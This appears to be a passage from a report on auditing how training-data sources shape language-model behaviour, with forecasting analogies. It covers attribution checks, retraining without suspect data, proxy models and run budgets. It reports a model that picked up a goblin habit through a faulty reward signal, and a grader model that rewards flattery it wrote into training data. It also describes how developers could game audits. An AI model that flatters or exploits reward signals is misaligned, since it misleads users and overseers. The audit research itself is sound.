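The report should give effects in the units of the behavior, such as a predicted change of 0.3 percentage points if a source's weight fell by 10%. Percentage shares would be misleading for influence functions because their values cancel out across the training set. If sources overlap, as when a news archive and a web crawl contain the same articles, the developer should test them together as well as separately.

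### Checking that the attributions add up

Forecasters compare the sum of their impact scores with the real change in forecast error. Ordinary influence functions have no such total to match, but a developer could make the comparison between two checkpoints of a training run. The change in a behavior φ is approximately

φ(end) − φ(start) ≈ Σ gₜᵀ Δθₜ

where Δθₜ is the change in the weights at step t, and gₜ is the average of the behavior's gradients before and after that step. The averaging serves the same purpose as Langland and Baker's two forecasts. The developer then divides each Δθₜ among the examples that caused it and adds up the results by source.

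With plain gradient descent, this division is simple because each example's gradient is a separate part of the step. AdamW complicates it by carrying earlier gradients forward, rescaling every weight's step and shrinking the weights slightly. One solution is to treat the rescaling as fixed, divide the carried-over gradients among the examples they came from, and list the shrinking as a separate item. dattri-LLM can record the information needed for this, which is the optimizer's state before and after each update.

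Suppose a model's score for complying with harmful requests rises from 0.20 to 0.30 during fine-tuning. The linear calculation attributes +0.07 to role-play conversations, +0.03 to coding problems, −0.02 to safety examples and +0.005 to the shrinking of the weights. These add up to 0.085, so the calculation accounts for 85% of the actual change. The developer still couldn't conclude that the score would have been 0.23 without the role-play conversations, because training on the other sources might have raised it anyway.

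This check is worth adopting for fine-tuning, where a developer can save every step. In pre-training, it is realistic only for selected stretches. A large gap between the sum of the attributions and the real change would be a reason to discard the attributions, but a small gap would not confirm that they divide the change correctly among sources.

### Checking on independent tests

An impact score can be too favorable when the forecast and the analysis used to check it share errors. A similar bias can arise when one language model both writes synthetic training data and grades the results. If that model rates flattery as helpful, it may write flattery into the data and then give the trained model high grades for it. The developer should therefore run the final test with new prompts and a different grader, and have people check a sample of the grades.

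Another independent test uses a source whose effect is already known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice tends to make a model behave badly even on unrelated questions. They then used different methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and trained again.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of misaligned answers after retraining |
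|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activations | 6.1% |
| Probe, a simple classifier of internal activations | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each example | 0% |

EK-FAC did little better than random removal, so a developer who ran this test would have reason to doubt its rankings for similar behaviors. A developer can use a planted test to reject a method, but passing the test isn't enough to approve one for general use. The probe and the language model did very well here, but they mostly failed when Rosser and Lee used them on broad habits that didn't come from one planted source.

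### Letting attribution nominate and withholding decide

The Navy's handling of the faulty MTSAT winds is a good model for an audit. The Navy used impact scores to find the problem data, then ran a denial experiment to test the decision to drop the winds. An AI audit could similarly retrain the model without the suspect data and, as a control, retrain it with randomly chosen data removed instead.

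Quirke and colleagues did this for hazardous biological knowledge. They took a 7-billion-weight model whose developers had filtered such material out of its training data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most of them from a collection of hazardous text. They then used MAGIC to rank the tokens by their effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% raised loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

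If withholding the nominated data doesn't remove a behavior, that data may still teach it, because other sources may teach the same thing. Rosser and Lee found that fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the habits they were trying to remove, including a tendency to present both sides of an argument. An auditor can learn more by also adding the data to a model that lacks the behavior. When Rosser and Lee retrained on the coding problems plus the documents ranked highest for refusal, the model began refusing harmful requests. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments with insecure code, models trained on the full dataset scored about 1% for malice, while models trained on only the most influential part scored about 10%.

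Withholding a source from training shows whether a model needs it to learn a behavior, which a developer must know when deciding whether to delete the source. Deciding whether to buy a similar source also requires a test that adds the data, to show whether it can produce the behavior.

This practice has the strongest case. The random controls are essential because removing any 10% of the data changes a model somewhat. The obstacle is the number of training runs, so the practice depends heavily on small models.

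### Can small models replace large ones?

Forecasters face a milder version of this problem. Healy and colleagues report that ECMWF tests changes to its ensemble system at lower resolution and with fewer members. The results are usually representative, but a minority of changes need testing at full resolution.

Developers likewise train small proxy models on different data and assume that the large model would respond in the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this assumption by training language models of several sizes on ten datasets and comparing their losses on six tests. Models with 57 million weights used 175 times less computation than models with 760 million, yet their losses generally rose and fell together from one dataset to another, even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance. But with 40-million-weight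 models, which used 370 times less computation, the match was poor on two tests of factual and reading questions.

The ten datasets differed greatly, and six each came from a single source. Removing one of 20 sources from a mixture is a much smaller change, so the match between small and large models would probably be less reliable.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that a routine setting, the learning rate, can change which of two datasets appears better. They trained 125-million-weight models on a web dataset called DCLM and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. DCLM was better at one learning rate, but the other version was better at a slightly higher one.

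They explain this by looking at a single training step. If v is the gradient of the loss on the test data, g the gradient on the training data, H the curvature of the test loss and η the learning rate, then

change in test loss ≈ −η vᵀg + ½η² gᵀHg

Suppose vᵀg is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 4 for A and 1 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by 0.0080. At 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14. The developer of a large model would tune the learning rate to suit the data, so a small test at one fixed rate can favor the wrong dataset.

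Wang and colleagues found that training the small model at a very low learning rate largely solved this. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between the 125-million-weight model and a carefully tuned 1-billion-weight model rose above 0.95. At the usual learning rate, many datasets ranked differently in the two models.

These results are encouraging for questions about a model's general loss, but audits often concern behavior. A tiny model may be unable to show deception or refuse a request sensibly, whatever its training data. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that very small proxies tend to be inaccurate even for mathematics and code, because they have not trained enough to learn these skills. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a good proxy should resemble the main model as closely as possible in design, training settings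 and data, which limits how much it can reduce computing.

A developer could partly avoid the problem by measuring how likely the small model is to produce a prewritten example of the behavior, since that probability can change before the model starts producing such answers itself. The developer could also repeat the most important tests at two or three model sizes. An effect that shrinks or changes sign as the models grow is not a safe basis for a claim about the largest one. For now, small models can help choose which sources to investigate and which mixtures to try, but they can't replace a full denial experiment on the model that people will use.

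### A budget for 20 sources

Suppose a developer wants to know how each of 20 sources affects a behavior, and considers a change of 0.5% worth detecting. Identical runs with different seeds vary with a standard deviation of 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs this many runs with the source and as many without it:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation/effect)² ≈ 16

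Withholding each source once requires 20 groups of runs plus a control group, or 336 runs. If the developer withholds only three sources flagged by attribution and three random ones for comparison, seven groups including the control are enough, for a total of 112 runs. If runs vary by 1%, each group needs about 63 runs instead of 16.

| Design | Runs if they vary by 0.5% | Runs if they vary by 1% |
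|---|---|---|
| Withhold each of 20 sources, equal groups | 336 | 1,323 |
| The same, with a larger control group | 237 | 941 |
| Three nominated and three random sources | 112 | 441 |
| Each run leaves out a different half of the sources | About 36 | About 128 |

The second design saves runs because every comparison uses the same controls. With 37 control runs, each source needs only ten of its own.

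The last design saves far more because every run provides information about all 20 sources. The developer includes each source in half of the runs, in a balanced pattern. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) connects work on training data with an established branch of statistics that plans such experiments for recipes, whose ingredients must add up to a fixed total.

The saving relies on the effects being roughly additive, which they aren't when different sources contain near-copies. Each model also lacks half of its usual sources, so the results share a weakness with forecasting experiments that use a sparse observing system. This design is therefore better for initial screening than for a final decision.

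Testing 20 sources at the 5% level would also produce one false alarm on average if none of them had an effect. A standard correction for this raises the number of runs in the first design from 336 to about 630. With only three nominated sources to confirm, the corrected total is about 147 runs, which is another reason to use attribution to choose which sources to test. But the smaller design can miss an important source that attribution did not nominate, and testing three random sources is only a weak check for such misses.

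Either design would be affordable for a small model but would cost billions of dollars for a leading one. By a common rule of thumb, training a 1-billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 83 hours on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 112 runs would cost around $23,000 and 336 runs about $70,000.

The developer should begin with several identical control runs to measure how much results vary between runs, because doubling that variation quadruples the number of runs needed to detect an effect of the same size. It also has to decide what, if anything, replaces a withheld source. Training on fewer tokens tests the combined effect of losing the source and training for less time, while filling the gap with more data from the other sources tests the effect of changing the mixture.

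### Repeating the audit when the data change

Forecasters recalculate impacts twice a day because both the weather and the observing network change. A developer has no reason to keep recalculating them for a finished model, but the results for one version may not apply to the next. Stored gradients also become outdated when the weights change.

OpenAI's trouble with goblins shows why it matters to find the cause of a behavior early. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in its responses as in others. The habit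 then spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same fondness for creature words when they began testing it.

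A sensible rule would be to repeat the audit whenever a developer changes a major data source, the data mixture or a reward signal, and before it trains a new model on an old model's outputs. The audit has to include reward signals as well as documents, because a search for influential text alone could have found many passages about goblins without finding the reward signal that had encouraged them.

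Repeating the whole audit every time would waste computing. The behavior tests need little enough to run on every checkpoint, source totals need some extra computing for each new version, and withholding tests can wait for an important change.

### Comparing methods and laboratories

Published scores for attribution methods are hard to compare because each group tests them differently. Quirke and colleagues report a correlation of 0.26 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 with Wikipedia text, Vary and colleagues report 0.46, and Liu and colleagues report 0.66. Quirke and Vary's groups both removed random subsets of the data, and Vary's group also averaged the estimates over ten models. Liu and colleagues removed single passages from a very short training run. The software made little difference under identical conditions. In Liu and colleagues' test, dattri-LLM's version of EK-FAC scored 0.66 and Bergson's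 scored 0.68.

A shared protocol would specify the model, the data, the behaviors, the removal test and the number of seeds. Researchers could start with an open model such as OLMo, whose training data anyone can examine. Schoenegger and Roth found that different families of methods often rank the same data differently, so the protocol should require removal tests as well as measures of agreement.

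Comparing AI laboratories would be harder. The forecasting centers that submit results to the Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation use many of the same instruments, so when data worsen forecasts at only one center, that center's system is probably at fault. AI developers may all use web crawls, but they filter and combine them differently. If only one model shows an unwanted behavior, the cause could be the data, the filters, the training or the model's design.

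Laboratories could still agree on behavior tests and broad source categories, and publish results in a common format without exchanging text. That would show which kinds of data repeatedly cause problems, though it would rarely identify the faulty step. Researchers can already compare methods on open models, but comparing results between laboratories depends on cooperation that doesn't seem to exist yet.

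### What developers disclose

Wang and colleagues write that data teams at leading AI companies routinely train small proxy models to decide on pre-training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how the developers of Soofi S, a 30-billion-weight model, chose its data this way. They compared a dozen mixtures in small training runs, using a recipe for a 1.7-billion-weight model and 100 billion tokens. They used the results to choose a mixture but did not expect them to predict how well the large model would perform.

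The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing individual data sources for a later stage of training. Each small run took half of its data from the established mixture and half from the new source. A source that makes up half of a test may make up 1% of the final mixture, so the test is better at revealing possible harm than at estimating its size. The developers also made training repeatable so that they could trace sudden jumps in the loss to particular batches, inspect them for bad data, and use what they found to build filters. Forecasters use impact scores in a similar way to decide where to look.

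Developers have also published research on attribution itself. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Anthropic's researchers applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. Such studies show that a laboratory can do the calculation, but not that it does so for every release. No developer of a leading model appears to regularly publish estimates of how each data source affects the model's behavior.

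Outsiders usually get a description of the data. Anthropic, for example, published a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. An auditor can use such a summary to decide which sources to ask about, but it doesn't show how those sources affected the model's behavior.

### Gaming and secret data

An outside auditor without the training data can test a model's behavior but can't trace it to sources. Developers have reasons to keep the data private, including licenses, personal information and competition. They could run the calculation themselves and share only the totals, but the auditor would have to trust that they used the right data.

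Developers would also have many ways to make their audit results look better. A developer that knows the test prompts can train on them. It can also combine a harmful archive with a larger harmless one so the average looks acceptable, or try several attribution methods and report the most flattering result. Data suppliers would have similar incentives if their payment depended on influence scores. Yu and colleagues found that irrelevant documents worded like the test question could push the true sources far down a ranking, so a supplier might earn credit by imitating likely questions. Weather forecasters have to worry about faulty instruments, but instrument makers can't change the weather to make their readings look better.

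Some safeguards are possible without publishing the data. The developer could record fingerprints of its training files and commit to a set of source categories before the auditor reveals the prompts. The auditor could choose which sources to withhold in small retraining runs, including some at random, and observe the runs. The auditor could also give the developer a harmless set of invented facts to mix into one source, then check whether the attribution method identifies that source. A developer could still hide files by leaving them out of the record, so the auditor would need access to the systems that feed data into training as well as to the final report.
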